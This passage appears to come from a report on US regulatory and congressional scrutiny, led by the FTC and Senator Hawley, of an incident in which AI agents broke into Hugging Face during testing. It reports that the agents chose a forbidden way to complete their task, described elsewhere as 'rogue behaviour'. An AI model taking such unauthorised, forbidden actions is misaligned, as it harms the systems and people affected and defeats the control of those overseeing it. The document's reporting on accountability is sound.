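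On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the executives. By 4 November, it had announced no formal action against Anthropic and no date for the testimony.

Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has said that companies must answer for harm their chatbots cause, and that the logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. OpenAI, by contrast, described the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Both descriptions could be partly true, since people set the task and decided how closely to watch the agents, and the agents chose a forbidden way to complete it.

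Ferguson also co-chairs a federal group that has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae. The order gives Kwon's promise of prompt notice some official backing, at least in the United States, though the penalty for a late report is unclear.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman on 9 September. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked 16 questions, demanded records by 1 October, and called it "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour.

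A charge of recklessness, in Marx's sense, depends on what the people who let testing continue knew about the risk. If OpenAI's account is right, the leaders who responded in July may have been badly informed rather than reckless. Hawley argues that the company knew, but the METR and Redwood review did not examine whether it did.

OpenAI replied publicly to the senators by pointing to the investigation it had already published, but it does not appear to have published answers to Hawley's questions. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress and gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Hawley will then lose his chairmanship, and his successor will decide whether to ask who at OpenAI knew about the warning in May.
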